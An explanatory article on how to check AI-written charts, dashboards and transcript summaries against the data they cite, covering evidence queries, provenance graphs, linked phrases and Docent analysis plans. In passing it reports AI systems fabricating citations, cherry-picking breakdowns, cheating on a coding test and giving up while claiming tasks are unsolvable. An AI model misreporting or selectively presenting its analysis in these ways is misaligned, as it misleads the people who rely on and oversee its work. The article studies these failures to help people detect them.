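# Checking AI-written dashboards, charts and summaries against the data they cite

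## What is an AI-written analysis, and what does it take to check one?

An AI-written analysis is a chart, table, dashboard or summary in which a language model chose the database query, computed the figures or wrote the text. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, an OpenAI finance analyst who wanted to compare revenue across regions used to spend hours searching 70,000 datasets and writing queries. The analyst now types a question into Slack and gets a finished chart in minutes. Someone reading that chart doesn't have to see the code behind it, which can be long. One example query in OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* runs to more than 180 lines. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar tool at Uber handles over 1.2 million queries a month.

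Commercial dashboard software has the same feature built in. Tableau, for example, has an assistant that writes an overview of a dashboard, comments on each chart, and offers "data-backed hypotheses of why something happened".

Researchers who test AI systems also use models this way, because they have more text than they can read. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, and each run leaves a transcript, which is the full record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that a single run can take thousands of steps. Readers of an evaluation with hundreds of runs therefore often get a page of model-written findings.

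Checking such a page means checking its claims one by one. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false by itself, and the underlying data are the records, tables or documents it came from. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) require that a reader be able to interpret a sentence knowing only when it was written. "He was 25 years old" fails this test because the reader can't tell who "he" is, unless the sentence is rewritten to name George Harrison and the album whose release fixes the date. Similarly, nobody can check "Failures rose by ten points" until it specifies what failed and since when.

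### From the data to the page

To produce an analysis, a model selects data, writes a query or some code, computes a value, draws a chart, writes a sentence about it and attaches a citation. The model can make a mistake at any of these steps, and the later steps do not correct it.

The simplest selection error is confusing two similar tables. An OpenAI employee complained of losing a lot of time to nearly identical tables, some of which include logged-out users while others don't. If a model picks the wrong table, its count is correct for that table but covers the wrong set of users.

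The next step is the query, an instruction to the database, usually written in SQL. If the query joins two tables in which records on each side match several on the other, the join repeats rows, and a later sum counts the same order more than once. The database reports no error, which is why OpenAI warns that such joins, along with faulty filters and unhandled empty values, "can silently invalidate results". Queries can also miss data. *AnalyticsGPT*, a 2026 paper on answering questions about scientific publications, describes a baseline system that made errors such as confusing topic identifiers with subject-area identifiers. The paper counts five questions out of 84 in which such errors left out critical data.

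The computation can be wrong even when every row is right. One agent that Ma and colleagues studied was asked for the average rating of books in a decade. It averaged each book's own average, so a book with two reviews counted as much as a book with two thousand. In another error they collected, which falls between reading the data and computing with it, a text pattern meant to find a book's year of publication matched part of its ISBN instead.

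Most errors seem to occur in these middle steps. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 sort three agents' wrong answers by cause. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a faulty plan and only 11% to the wrong choice of data. The exact shares are uncertain, since a second model gave 44%, 42% and 13%, but both models found data selection to be by far the least common cause. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) similarly reports that stronger models make fewer mistakes about which data and variables to use, while mistakes about method and how variables relate persist. This makes checking harder, because readers can spot a wrong table more easily than a wrong formula.

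A chart can distort a correct number. If the axis is truncated to start at 35, a bar for 50 is three times as high as a bar for 40. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) lists a dozen such faults. Truncated axes make up 8.7% of the instances in its Misviz collection. The largest category, at 32.6%, is drawings whose sizes are out of proportion to the data.

When the model writes its sentences, it may state something the data do not contain. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for models that analyse data in conversation, gives the example of a claim that sales rose 15% in 2020 when the dataset has no such figure or no entries for 2020.

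The last item is the citation, a reference that accompanies a claim and points to a source, a passage, a table row or a query. The typical failure is a fabricated reference, which cites a work or page that does not exist. In the tests reported in *AnalyticsGPT*, the systems sometimes invented DOI links (the permanent web identifiers of articles) even though they had retrieved the right article numbers.

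### Four kinds of claim

What counts as a check depends on the kind of claim.

Some claims copy a value from the data, such as "run 17 ended after 600 seconds." A person or a program can check such a claim by comparing it with the record. This shows whether the value was copied correctly, though the record itself might be wrong.

Other claims state a computed value, such as a total, a rate or a difference. The checker has to repeat the calculation, because opening one record isn't enough to confirm the value. Ideally, the checker does this with an evidence query, a stored database query that should return the published figure when someone runs it again. Even if the number matches, the checker still has to confirm that the query computes what the sentence names. Rashkin and colleagues give an example in which a source lists the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model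 gives the running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but accepting the claim also requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions.

A third kind reports a model's judgement of a text record. A scanner is a program, often a model with a prompt, that searches transcripts for a stated behaviour. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) prints the instructions for one that grades how far broken tools or services disrupted a run. A grade of 0 means no evidence of a problem, 1 means minor or ambiguous evidence, 2 means a clear failure that the agent worked around, and 3 means a failure that the agent could not overcome. A single tool error is enough for a 2, but a reader might well call one brief connection error "minor" and give it a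 1. Since the choice between the two grades can't be settled by arithmetic, checking it takes a person who compares the transcript, or at least the relevant passage, with the written criteria.

Readers can easily mistake judgements of this kind for computed values. "Tools failed in 12% of runs" looks like a count, and the percentage may be calculated correctly, but a model judged whether each run counted as a failure. Docent, Transluce's tool for searching transcripts, visibly separates computation from judgement. Its query steps give the same result every time, and its "reading" steps send each record to a model.

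The last kind of claim is an interpretation, such as that one thing caused another, that one model is better, or that a firm should change its prices. Tableau gives "What impacted the improved CSAT scores at Meadowbrook in May?" as a question its assistant can take (CSAT is customer satisfaction). It also tells users not to ask about factors outside the dashboard, such as the stock market, unless their data source covers them, so any cause the assistant proposes comes from the fields it has. A reader can't confirm such a claim by looking up a row in a table. Checking it means looking for rival explanations and for data that would distinguish between them, or running an experiment. Ma and colleagues left questions like "why are my sales going down?" out of their benchmark because they have no single stable answer to grade against.

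One sentence often contains several kinds of claim. For example, "B failed half its runs because its tools were slow" contains a computed value and a cause. A query can confirm the value but not the cause, yet a citation at the end of the sentence looks as if it covers both.

### Three tests for a cited claim

The easiest test is whether the cited item exists. A person can follow the link or look up the row, and a program can do this for thousands of citations. This test catches only fabricated references.

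A harder test is support, which means that the cited material, read alone, makes the claim true. Rashkin and colleagues ask whether a typical listener would agree that the claim holds "according to" the source. This test deliberately leaves the source's own accuracy to a separate check. It also leaves unclear how to treat background knowledge, as the three films show.

The hardest test is whether a claim fairly represents all the relevant data. A claim can fail this test even when its citation fully supports it, because the problem is in data it doesn't cite. *MithraDetective* (2020), which describes a system for detecting cherry-picked trends, gives the example of temperature records. An author who picks a short enough period and the right places can misrepresent the course of climate change using only genuine figures.

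*Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking* (2019), a paper on computational fact-checking, treats a claim as a query with adjustable settings. If the claim compares totals over two periods of equal length, for example, the checker shifts the periods a little, runs each variant and compares the results with the original. The paper calls a claim fair if the variants give the same result on average, and robust if it is hard to find a variant that weakens it. It also counts how many variants give a stronger result than the original. A claim that is stronger than nearly all its variants looks hand-picked.

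The procedure still needs someone to judge, based on the subject, which variants matter. For a claim about a mayor's record, periods near the mayor's term are relevant but periods decades away are not. The same method can also be used to find support for a claim. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) describes a search for natural-looking subgroups in which a claim the user wants to make is true. A model that tries many breakdowns of a dataset and reports the most striking one could do much the same without being asked.

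### An invented example: 200 runs

The following numbers are invented. Two models, A and B, each attempt 100 runs of a test with a time limit.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 60 | 50 |
| Failures | 40 | 50 |
| Failures by time-out | 20 | 35 |
| Other failures | 20 | 15 |

A generated summary contains the sentence "70% of B's runs time out" and cites this table. The citation points to the right table, but the claim is false because 35 of B's 100 runs timed out, which is 35%. The model correctly calculated that 70% of B's *failures* (35 of 50) were time-outs, but described this as a share of all runs. Catching this error requires checking that the table supports the claim, not only that it exists.

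The summary also concludes that "B is the weaker model", but this depends on including the timed-out runs. The table shows 50 failures for B and 40 for A. Without the timed-out runs, A has the slightly higher failure rate, at 25% (20 of 80) compared with 23% (15 of 65) for B.

This casts doubt on the conclusion but doesn't show that it is false. Excluding the timed-out runs could bias the comparison, because they may well be the harder ones. If every timed-out run had succeeded given more time, B would have failed 15 runs and A 20. If none had, the counts would stay at 50 for B and 40 for A. Either model could therefore be the better one. Even the original ten-point gap is weak evidence at this sample size, since two equally good models would differ by that much roughly one time in six or seven.

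The meaning of "weaker" also matters. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tight budget undermines a test of general ability, but is part of what the score measures when the test is of one particular model, set-up and budget. B's time-outs are real failures for a customer who needs answers within ten minutes.

Something similar happened on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test in which agents work at a computer's command line. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of all failed trials ended in a time-out. The share varied with the harness, the program that gives a model its tools. It was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI, though different models ran in each. These are shares of failures, but a careless summary could present them as shares of all runs, as the invented one did. Buchanan and colleagues then tested the effect of a longer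 time limit, which the table above cannot show, by raising the limit to as much as 32 times the original. GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with one called Terminus-2, and most of that gap closed. They conclude that the gap reflected speed more than capability.

### Why reading the page is not enough

"70% of B's runs time out" and "70% of B's failures are time-outs" read equally well and come with the same citation, so a reader who sees only the sentence has no reason to prefer one over the other. Nor can the reader detect a sum over repeated rows or a count from the wrong table if the number looks plausible.

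*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical analyst, Alex, who wants to know how many distinct products bought in November were returned. His AI assistant answers 5 and explains its steps. Alex reads the explanation and skims the code, notices nothing wrong, and accepts the answer. Two colleagues who did the work by hand got 2. Alex learns from the mismatch that something is wrong, and he finds the error by looking at a colleague's intermediate data. The assistant had counted the units returned instead of the distinct products.

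So a check needs information that the page doesn't show, called provenance, which is the record of the data and steps that produced a result. An evidence query is part of that record, but it runs against whatever the database holds at that moment, and Tableau cautions that its assistant's summaries may change whenever the underlying data refresh. A figure that was right on Monday can therefore fail to reappear on Tuesday even if nobody made a mistake. To distinguish changed data from a real error, the checker also needs a snapshot, a stored copy of the data or page as it stood when the model wrote the claim.

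## How can a number or a chart be tied to the data it came from?

If a citation only names a table, the reader must still find the right cells, repeat the calculation and decide whether the sentence matches the result. A system can save much of this work by storing the link between claim and data while the model is writing, when the query and intermediate values are still available. For tables and databases, researchers have built four main kinds of link, which cover a single value, a whole calculation, a chain of reasoning, or a phrase such as "faster than". Summaries of text records need other methods because the records have no fields to link to.

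### A pointer in place of the number

One way to prevent a model from miscopying a number is to have a program insert it. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave models a data file with named fields, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and asked for a summary. The model had to write a field's name, such as `visitor.city`, in double curly brackets wherever a value from the file belonged. A small program then replaced each name with the stored value. The reader sees "Portland" and can hover over it to see which field it came from. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined", so the mistake is at least visible.

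The model can still point to the wrong field. If a player has eight rebounds and eight assists, a sentence about his rebounds reads correctly with either pointer, but only one is right. Three members of the team checked every pointer in 20 game summaries and judged 99.77% of GPT-3.5's and 99.52% of GPT-4's to be right. They also tried a program that searched the data for values matching those in the finished text, and its links were right only 35.40% and 46.10% of the time. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the exact scores matter little now, but the gap still matters because it comes from repeated values in the data. When several fields hold an eight, nobody can tell from the number alone which field the writer meant.

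Adding pointers reduced the quality of the text only slightly. When the model had first seen two examples, its short biographies with pointers were about as close to the reference texts as ordinary output. The basketball summaries with pointers were usually somewhat less close than ordinary ones. In every setting, at most 4% of outputs contained a pointer that the program couldn't resolve.

The brackets can also hold arithmetic, so a model can give a half-time score by adding the fields for the first two quarters. This helps with accuracy too. On a set of school mathematics problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75% when it wrote its calculations as expressions for the program to evaluate, and 64% when it did the arithmetic in prose.

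The words around a pointer can still be wrong, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. In the invented example of 200 runs, a model could point to B's 35 time-outs and its 50 failures, have the program divide one by the other, and write "of B's runs" after the result, which is actually a share of B's failures. Their 60 test readers worked about 20% faster with the links but were no better at finding errors.

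### Running the query again

Most figures in a business report need a longer calculation than fits in a pair of brackets. Singh and Sharma (2026), in *From Question-First to Analyst-First*, describe a commercial system that writes standing reports on a company's data, such as a summary of its sales tax. For each figure, the agent that writes the report supplies two routes to the same number. One is the report's own series of SQL steps, whose last column the software adds up or averages. The other is a separate evidence query that returns a single number. Before publication, a program that contains no language model runs the evidence query and compares the results:

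|derived − evidence| / max(|derived|, |evidence|, ε) ≤ 0.01

Here "derived" is the value from the report's steps, "evidence" is the value from the evidence query, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The two values may differ by at most 1% of the larger one.

The check needs some tolerance because the two routes may round or add in a different order. One per cent is generous for this, though operators can change it. In one of the published reports, the two routes to a tax figure of about 9.8 million rupees could have differed by nearly 100,000 rupees without failing the check. The limit catches a wrong column or a misplaced factor of ten, but not a filter that drops half a per cent of the invoices.

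The software withholds a whole view (one page of a report, with its charts and table) if any figure in it fails the comparison, if the evidence query fails to run, or if a chart refers to a column that doesn't exist. If every view is withheld, the report doesn't appear. Readers therefore never see a figure that failed, but they get no error message, so they don't learn that something is missing.

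The system handles charts in the same way. Software draws them from a stored specification without using a model. The chart, the table and the headline figures all use the same result rows, so they can't show different values, and the height of every bar is tied to a query. When the data change, the software reruns the stored queries and redraws the page. A bar chart with a truncated axis would still pass, because the comparison covers only the numbers.

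Singh and Sharma's system also guards against joins that repeat rows. Before relying on a join, it checks that at least half of the distinct values in one column occur in the other and, to prevent double counting, that no value occurs twice in the column being matched against.

There is little evidence that this works. The system ran for one customer with accounting data in ten tables, where it accepted 22 joins and produced seven reports. Singh and Sharma collected no ground truth on whether the reports were correct, and they make no benchmark claims. Their account shows that a company can run such a check on every figure before publication, but not how many errors the check stops.

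### A wrong query reproduces its own error

Suppose the 200 invented runs are in a table called `runs`, with one row per run and columns for the model and the outcome. To back the sentence "70% of B's runs time out", a model might store this evidence query:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN outcome = 'time-out' THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*)
FROM runs
WHERE model = 'B'
  AND outcome <> 'success';
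```

The query divides B's time-outs by the number of rows it selects. Its last line removes the successes, which leaves only 50 rows, so the result is 35 divided by 50, or 70%. If the report's own steps use the same filter, the derived value is also 70, the difference is zero, and the program approves the figure. Rerunning the query on the same data will always lead to the same approval, even though the sentence is false.

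Without its last line, the query divides by all 100 runs and returns 35. The formula then gives |70 − 35| / 70 = 0.5, which is fifty times the limit, and the software withholds the figure. The check catches this mistake because it affects only one route, and would miss a mistake that affected both. In Singh and Sharma's system, the same agent writes both routes from the same instructions, so a misunderstanding about what to count will probably end up in both. They acknowledge that the check guards "arithmetic faithfulness, not definitional correctness".

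If rerunning the stored query on the data gives the same number, the model didn't make the number up or miscopy it. The remaining, narrower question is whether the query computes the quantity the sentence names.

Printing the two counts behind each percentage makes that question easier to answer. "70% (35 of 50)" looks wrong to anyone who knows that B had 100 runs. It is more thorough to give a second person the sentence and the table, but not the query, and ask for the figure. That person would most likely count all of B's runs and get 35%. Alex's two colleagues got the right count of returned products this way. Someone who starts by reading the stored query is less likely to notice the mistake, because the query looks reasonable and returns the expected number.

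### Following a claim back through a graph

An evidence query supports one figure, but a conclusion often rests on several figures and some reasoning. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) records the whole path from file to conclusion as a graph, with arrows from each piece of data or claim to whatever the agent built on it.

The agent works in Python, and the graph grows in three ways. When the agent's code creates a variable, software analyses the code and draws arrows to that variable from the ones used to compute it. To state a fact, the agent calls a function named `bind` with a sentence containing blanks and the variables that fill them. This is the pointer method, but the pointer leads to a computed result. The software rejects a sentence without blanks, so the agent can't use `bind` for a statement that has no data attached. To draw a conclusion that no single variable contains,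 the agent calls `infer` with a list of earlier claims, a written reason and the conclusion. At the end, the agent marks its final claims, and the software traces the arrows back from them and keeps everything they depend on.

For example, Warehouse A holds 120 units and sells 30 a day, and deliveries take six days. The code divides 120 by 30, `bind` produces "Warehouse A will stock out in 4 days", and `infer` combines this with two similar facts to conclude that A should be restocked first. A reader who disagrees with that conclusion can say whether the fault is in the division, the sentence or the inference.

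In the larger case, the agent received seven files, including a table of 138,236 card payments from 2023, and was asked for a research report on anything notable. It worked for 29 turns and ended with 33 final claims. Each payment has an ACI code, and one claim is that payments with code G had a fraudulent-dispute rate of 42.28% over 25,463 transactions, while no other code had a rate above 0.00%. The claim is linked to a short piece of code that groups the payments by ACI code, averages the column that flags disputes, and sorts the groups. A reader who doubts the 42.28% can go straight to that calculation instead of searching 29 turns of log.

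A reader can also check the claims against each other. The 25,463 payments with code G have a dispute rate of 42.28%, so about 10,766 of them were disputed. That is 7.79% of all 138,236 payments, the same as the overall dispute rate given in another claim. The match means that practically every disputed payment had code G.

The report's main conclusion treats overlapping findings as independent. The agent used `infer` to conclude that fraud risk is concentrated in code G (42.28%), in credit cards (10.65%) and in payments to one restaurant through one card scheme (10%). It reasoned that these findings "independently identify channels" with rates far above the average. But another claim puts the dispute rate for payments without a credit card at 0.00%, so practically every disputed payment was a credit-card payment with code G. The first two findings describe the same 10,766 or so disputes,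 sorted by different columns, and the restaurant's disputes are a subset of them. The reasoning is faulty even though every arrow in this part of the graph leads to a real calculation. The graph does make the fault easier to find, because it lists the premises beside the conclusion.

Two other claims are misleading in ways their links don't reveal. The report says that hour 8 has the highest dispute rate, 6.43%, in the window from 8 to 10 a.m. That may be true, but the overall rate is 7.79%, so some other hour of the day must be worse, and a reader who takes hour 8 for the daily peak would be misled. The report also gives card fees as 10% to 99% of a payment, with a mean of 54.3%, which is far more than merchants are charged. The column probably uses a smaller unit, such as hundredths of a percent, and the agent added a percent sign. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the check in `bind`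 "enforces provenance, not semantic truth".

To compare systems, Jin and colleagues split each answer into single claims and had a model judge what share of them a checker could recover from the evidence the system left behind. Their own 8-billion-parameter model reached 87.61%. GPT-5.4, working in an ordinary loop of code and results, reached 78.52%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.57%. This isn't surprising, since they trained their model to leave such evidence and the others had no such training. On the tasks themselves, their model scored about the same overall as Claude Opus 4.5 (73.68 against 73.22).

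A system can apparently trace nearly everything it writes and still fail to answer the question. A version of the model that skipped the training on complete tasks scored 95.01% on the same measure of traceability, higher than the full version. But it scored only 6.22 on TableBench, a set of questions about tables, compared with 73.58 for the full version.

### Selecting a phrase to see its data

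Many claims in a report, such as "training was faster" or "the extra layer does not further improve accuracy", depend on data but contain no number to replace with a pointer. In *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents*, Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) turn such phrases into small programs written in Fluid, a programming language that tracks the data each output depends on. When a reader hovers over "does not further improve", the page highlights the table entries behind the phrase. If those entries change so that accuracy does rise, the text changes to "further improves".

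The author starts with a finished text and a table. One model marks phrases that could be computed from the table, and the author picks one. A second model writes a Fluid expression for that phrase, and the software runs it and compares the output with the original phrase. If they differ or the expression fails, the second model receives the error message and tries again. If a mismatch persists, the author can conclude that the sentence was wrong and use the computed wording. If the two match, the author looks at the highlighted data and accepts or rejects the link.

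Piscitelli and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on tables and descriptions from scientific articles. It wrote a correct expression in 74.9% of cases when it was given the phrase to produce, and in 57.1% when it wasn't. It did best at finding a minimum or maximum (97%) and worst at differences (20%) and rankings (0%). Current models would probably do better.

They take the drop from 74.9% to 57.1% as a sign that the model relies on explicit cues to resolve ambiguous phrases. Showing the model the phrase is also risky, because the phrase reveals which answer to reach. Given the sentence about B's time-outs and the target "70", the loop would reject the correct query, which returns 35, and ask for another attempt. If the model then tried dividing by failures, its result would match the target. Linking a finished text to its data can therefore produce a justification for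 an error, and only the author's inspection at the end could catch it.

To find expressions that are right by accident, Piscitelli and colleagues changed the tables by hand and checked whether each expression still gave the right output. They found at least one such error in 121 of 300 test runs, although 42 of those runs still ended in success. In one case, only the altered table showed that an expression meant to read the training time of a model called LSTM was reading the row for a different model, LSTM2.

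The same technique exposes the wrong denominator. If someone adds 100 successful runs for B to a copy of the table, the share of B's runs that time out should fall by half, from 35% to 17.5%. But the stored query still returns 70 because it excludes successes. Whoever runs this test needs to know only that the answer should change, not what the right answer is. So far, Piscitelli and colleagues have used such tests to evaluate their tool and have not built them into it.

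### Which tests the links cover

All four designs catch fabricated references almost automatically, because the software has to find the cited field, query or variable before it can print anything. They only partly check whether the data supports a claim, and they don't check whether the claim represents the data fairly.

| Design | Does the cited item exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim fair to all the data? |
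|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer to a field | Yes | The value, but not the words around it | Not tested |
| Evidence query | Yes | The arithmetic, but not the definition | Not tested |
| Claim graph | Yes | The values; someone must judge the wording and each inference | Not tested |
| Linked phrase | Yes | Values and some comparisons, if the author has checked the expression | Not tested |

The last column is empty because each link starts from a claim that the model published. VeriGraph's final graph, for example, contains only what the final claims depend on. If the agent computed a breakdown that supported the opposite conclusion but didn't use it, the graph omits that breakdown, although its code remains in the stored log. Withholding views that fail their comparison has a similar effect. If the only view with bad news is withheld, the reader gets a report with only good news and no sign that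 a view is missing.

A stored query does make the fairness test easier to run by hand, since each variant of the claim takes only a small edit. To test "B is the weaker model", a reader could add a condition to exclude the timed-out runs, which reverses the ranking of the two models. But the reader has to think of that variant, since the link doesn't include it.

### A news story with linked claims

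Lin, El and colleagues (2026), in *Data Journalist Agent*, applied claim-level links to whole news stories and compared the results with journalists' work. Their system, Data2Story, uses several agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.7, to turn a dataset into an interactive web article. One agent searches the web for background, one writes and runs the analysis code, and others choose an angle, design the visuals and build the page. A final agent, the Inspector, splits the page into sentences, charts and interactive elements, and links each one to the line of code that produced it or to a web address.

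Lin and colleagues compared Data2Story's articles with published human-written ones on the same 18 datasets. The human-written articles came from *The Economist*, the visual-essay site *The Pudding*, and TidyTuesday, a community project for data analysis. The researchers had GPT-5.4, a model from another company, try to trace every factual claim by running code or opening the cited page. It succeeded for 93% of the claims in Data2Story's articles and 25% of those in the human-written ones.

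The two numbers come from different tasks. For Data2Story's articles, the checking model received the Inspector's full record. For the human articles, it had only the raw data and the published text, and it had to guess how the journalist had done the calculation. The 25% therefore shows how often a model can reconstruct a calculation without a record of it. Lin and colleagues state that neither figure measures how many claims are correct. A fairer comparison would have also given the checker the journalists' code and notes.

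Lin and colleagues recruited 53 people online, and each read a Data2Story article and its human-written counterpart without being told which was which. Of these readers, 39 preferred Data2Story's version, 13 preferred the human one, and one called it a tie. On a seven-point scale, Data2Story's articles averaged 4.21 and the journalists' averaged 3.38, with the largest gap on transparency about data and methods. The evidence is limited, with about three readers per pair and no editors among the judges. Readers could probably also tell which article a machine had written from the Inspector's code references. Ratings showed no clear difference for the essays from *The Pudding*, where design teams spend weeks on a single piece.

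The links explain only part of this preference. In a separate test with a model as the judge, hiding them lowered the transparency score from 5.94 to 4.28 but hardly affected the scores for design, narrative and insight. Even without the links, the judge rated Data2Story's articles above the human-written ones, at 4.60 against 3.87.

Data2Story also relied on the journalists' work. In 14 of the 18 cases, its article cites the human article for at least some claims, and for the pieces from *The Pudding*, 44.3% of claims cite it. Lin and colleagues explain that the human article serves as the dataset in those cases. Such a claim counts as traceable if the cited page supports it, but it is traced only as far as the article that Data2Story is competing with.

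Data2Story's versions included 50.4% of the claims in the human articles. Much of the rest came from reporting outside the data. For example, a human article on repair cafés, where volunteers fix broken household goods, drew on expert testimony to blame manufacturers for withholding diagnostic tools and parts. Data2Story used the same dataset to rank which items people manage to repair, but did not give a cause.

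A chart can be correctly linked to its data and still leave out something important. *The Economist*'s chart for an article on football managers put managers and star players on the same axis, so readers could see that a star can add ten points a season and a manager rarely more than two. Data2Story plotted only the managers. Even if every point on its chart were linked to the data, readers couldn't tell from the links that it left out the players, and so the comparison the article was about.

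## How can a summary of text records be tied to the passages behind it?

A pointer needs a named field, and an evidence query needs columns to compute with. A transcript has only a few fields like this, including the model's name, the score and the running time. The rest is the text of what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and what its tools returned. No field holds the value behind a sentence like "the agent gave up early in a third of its failed runs". A person or a model has to read the runs to work it out, and anyone checking the sentence needs to know which runs and lines to open.

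Evaluators have far more transcripts than they can read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an evaluation that produced 6,390 samples, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, and a thousand of them take about four months of full-time reading. Reading a few at random reveals common problems but often misses rare ones. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none.

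A pass rate doesn't show why runs failed. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found several agents that often gave up on difficult tasks. In about 30% of their messages, these agents said the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. Two agents had tool-call rates below 50%, although their instructions required a tool call every turn. A pass rate counts such runs as ordinary failures, even if a better set-up would have let the agent succeed.

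### Queries and readings in one plan

Evaluators can ask a coding agent to go through the logs and report what it finds. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may parse data incorrectly, make unjustified assumptions or cherry-pick examples, and that none of this shows in the final report. The agent's important choices are somewhere in hundreds of lines of log. To address this, Transluce released a Docent feature in June 2026 that has the coding agent write its analysis as a short Python script made of separate steps. Docent displays the steps in order, each with its input and output.

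Each step is either a database query or a reading by a model. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives an example that finds common mistakes in a collection of runs:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A reading step sends each transcript to a small model and asks for a summary of the agent's mistakes in one or two sentences.
3. A query gathers the 100 summaries into a single row.
4. A reading step sends that row to a larger model, which sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories.

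Each row that a query returns triggers one model call, and the row's columns fill the blanks in the prompt. Step 2 makes 100 calls and step 4 makes one. By default, the model receives all the messages in a run but none of the run's metadata, such as the score. The script can add selected metadata or pass only part of a transcript, such as the last five messages. Messages in an excerpt keep their original numbers, so a citation still leads to the right place in the full transcript.

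The query language, DQL, is a restricted form of SQL that can only read data, works on one collection at a time, and returns at most 10,000 rows. A list of runs from a larger collection is therefore incomplete unless the script fetches it in several parts.

Docent works out from the script which steps depend on which. If the prompt in step 2 refers to a column from step 1, Docent records the dependency, and no step runs until the script requests a result. This produces a graph somewhat like VeriGraph's, but before the analysis runs. The user can therefore read every prompt and selection in advance and approve the reading steps one by one or all together.

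In Transluce's demonstration, a model looks for cheating on a programming test called SWE-rebench. The first query selects 200 runs that had all solved their task. A user who reads that line knows that any cheating rate the plan reports is a share of successful runs. Without that line, a summary could easily present the rate as a share of all runs, the same error as in "70% of B's runs time out".

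Approval is optional, however. Users can set their account to approve reading steps automatically, and a script can override that setting to require or skip approval. In some of its sample prompts, Transluce tells the coding agent to accept the plan and go on to the report. In these cases, people can still inspect the plan afterwards, but nobody has looked at it before the models start reading.

After a reading step runs, Docent shows a table with one row for each response. The script can require each response to have a fixed form, such as a label of "match" or "no match" and a written explanation. If the script turns on citations for the explanation, the model has to tie it to specific passages in its input. The label has no citation of its own, so a reader who doubts a "match" starts with the explanation. In query results, Docent turns any column of run IDs into links to the transcripts.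 If the coding agent leaves that column out, the reader sees a count but can't open the runs it covers.

### How far a citation reaches

Transluce points out that a step can cite only what the plan passed directly into it. In the example above, the model in step 4 was given the summaries from step 2 but no transcripts. If it writes that agents often edited the wrong file, it can cite only those summaries, and the reader has to go from the summary to the transcript to see what the agent did. Suppose a summary records that an agent edited the wrong file but omits that it noticed and undid the change. Step 4 then counts the corrected slip the same way as an uncorrected mistake, even though its citation to the summary is accurate.

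Counts need similar care. If the model in step 4 writes that 38 of the 100 runs belong to one category, it has tallied a long list itself. The script can compute the count instead. It takes the category names from step 4, adds a reading step that must assign each transcript one of those names, and counts the labels with a query. A model still judges each run, but each counted run now has its own row, label and transcript.

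Comparisons are riskier because, as Transluce warns, a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to produce a difference "even if that difference is not valid". Citations do little to prevent this. Any two long transcripts differ in many ways, so the model can quote a passage accurately from each and the contrast between them can still be due to chance in those two runs.

Transluce recommends using comparisons to propose hypotheses and rating transcripts separately to test them. For example, to find out whether one model explores files less than another before it starts writing code, the user has a model rate the exploration in each transcript, then looks at a chart of the ratings. Reading steps don't include metadata by default, so the rating model can rate a transcript without being told which system produced it. Transluce also advises against asking questions whose answers aren't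 in the transcripts, because models are more likely to make something up when the evidence is missing.

### Time-outs on Terminal-Bench

Transluce used Docent to find out why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same harness. The newer model timed out more often (49% against 29%), although the test's system prompt never mentions a time limit. Transluce concluded that the drop came from time-outs rather than performance, according to *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on the website of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown.

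A reader can check much of this without trusting a model's judgement. Transluce gives the ID of the collection and the prompt that starts the analysis, so anyone with access to Docent can open the runs. The score gap is an average per model. The time-outs are probably a stored value too: in a listing of other models' runs on the same test, Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, records the error that ended a trial, such as "AgentTimeoutError". A query along these lines would return both figures, though the field names here are invented because every collection has its own:

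```sql
SELECT metadata_json->>'model' AS model,
       COUNT(*) AS runs,
       SUM(CASE WHEN metadata_json->>'error' = 'AgentTimeoutError'
                THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS time_outs,
       AVG(CAST(metadata_json->>'score' AS DOUBLE PRECISION)) AS mean_score
FROM agent_runs
GROUP BY metadata_json->>'model'
```

The `runs` column matters because "49%" could be a share of all runs or only of the failed ones. 3Blue1Brown's phrase "times out at nearly twice the rate" suggests all runs, and dividing `time_outs` by `runs` would show whether that's right. The reader can then open a few timed-out runs to see whether the agent was still making progress when time ran out, and read the system prompt to confirm that it doesn't mention the time limit.

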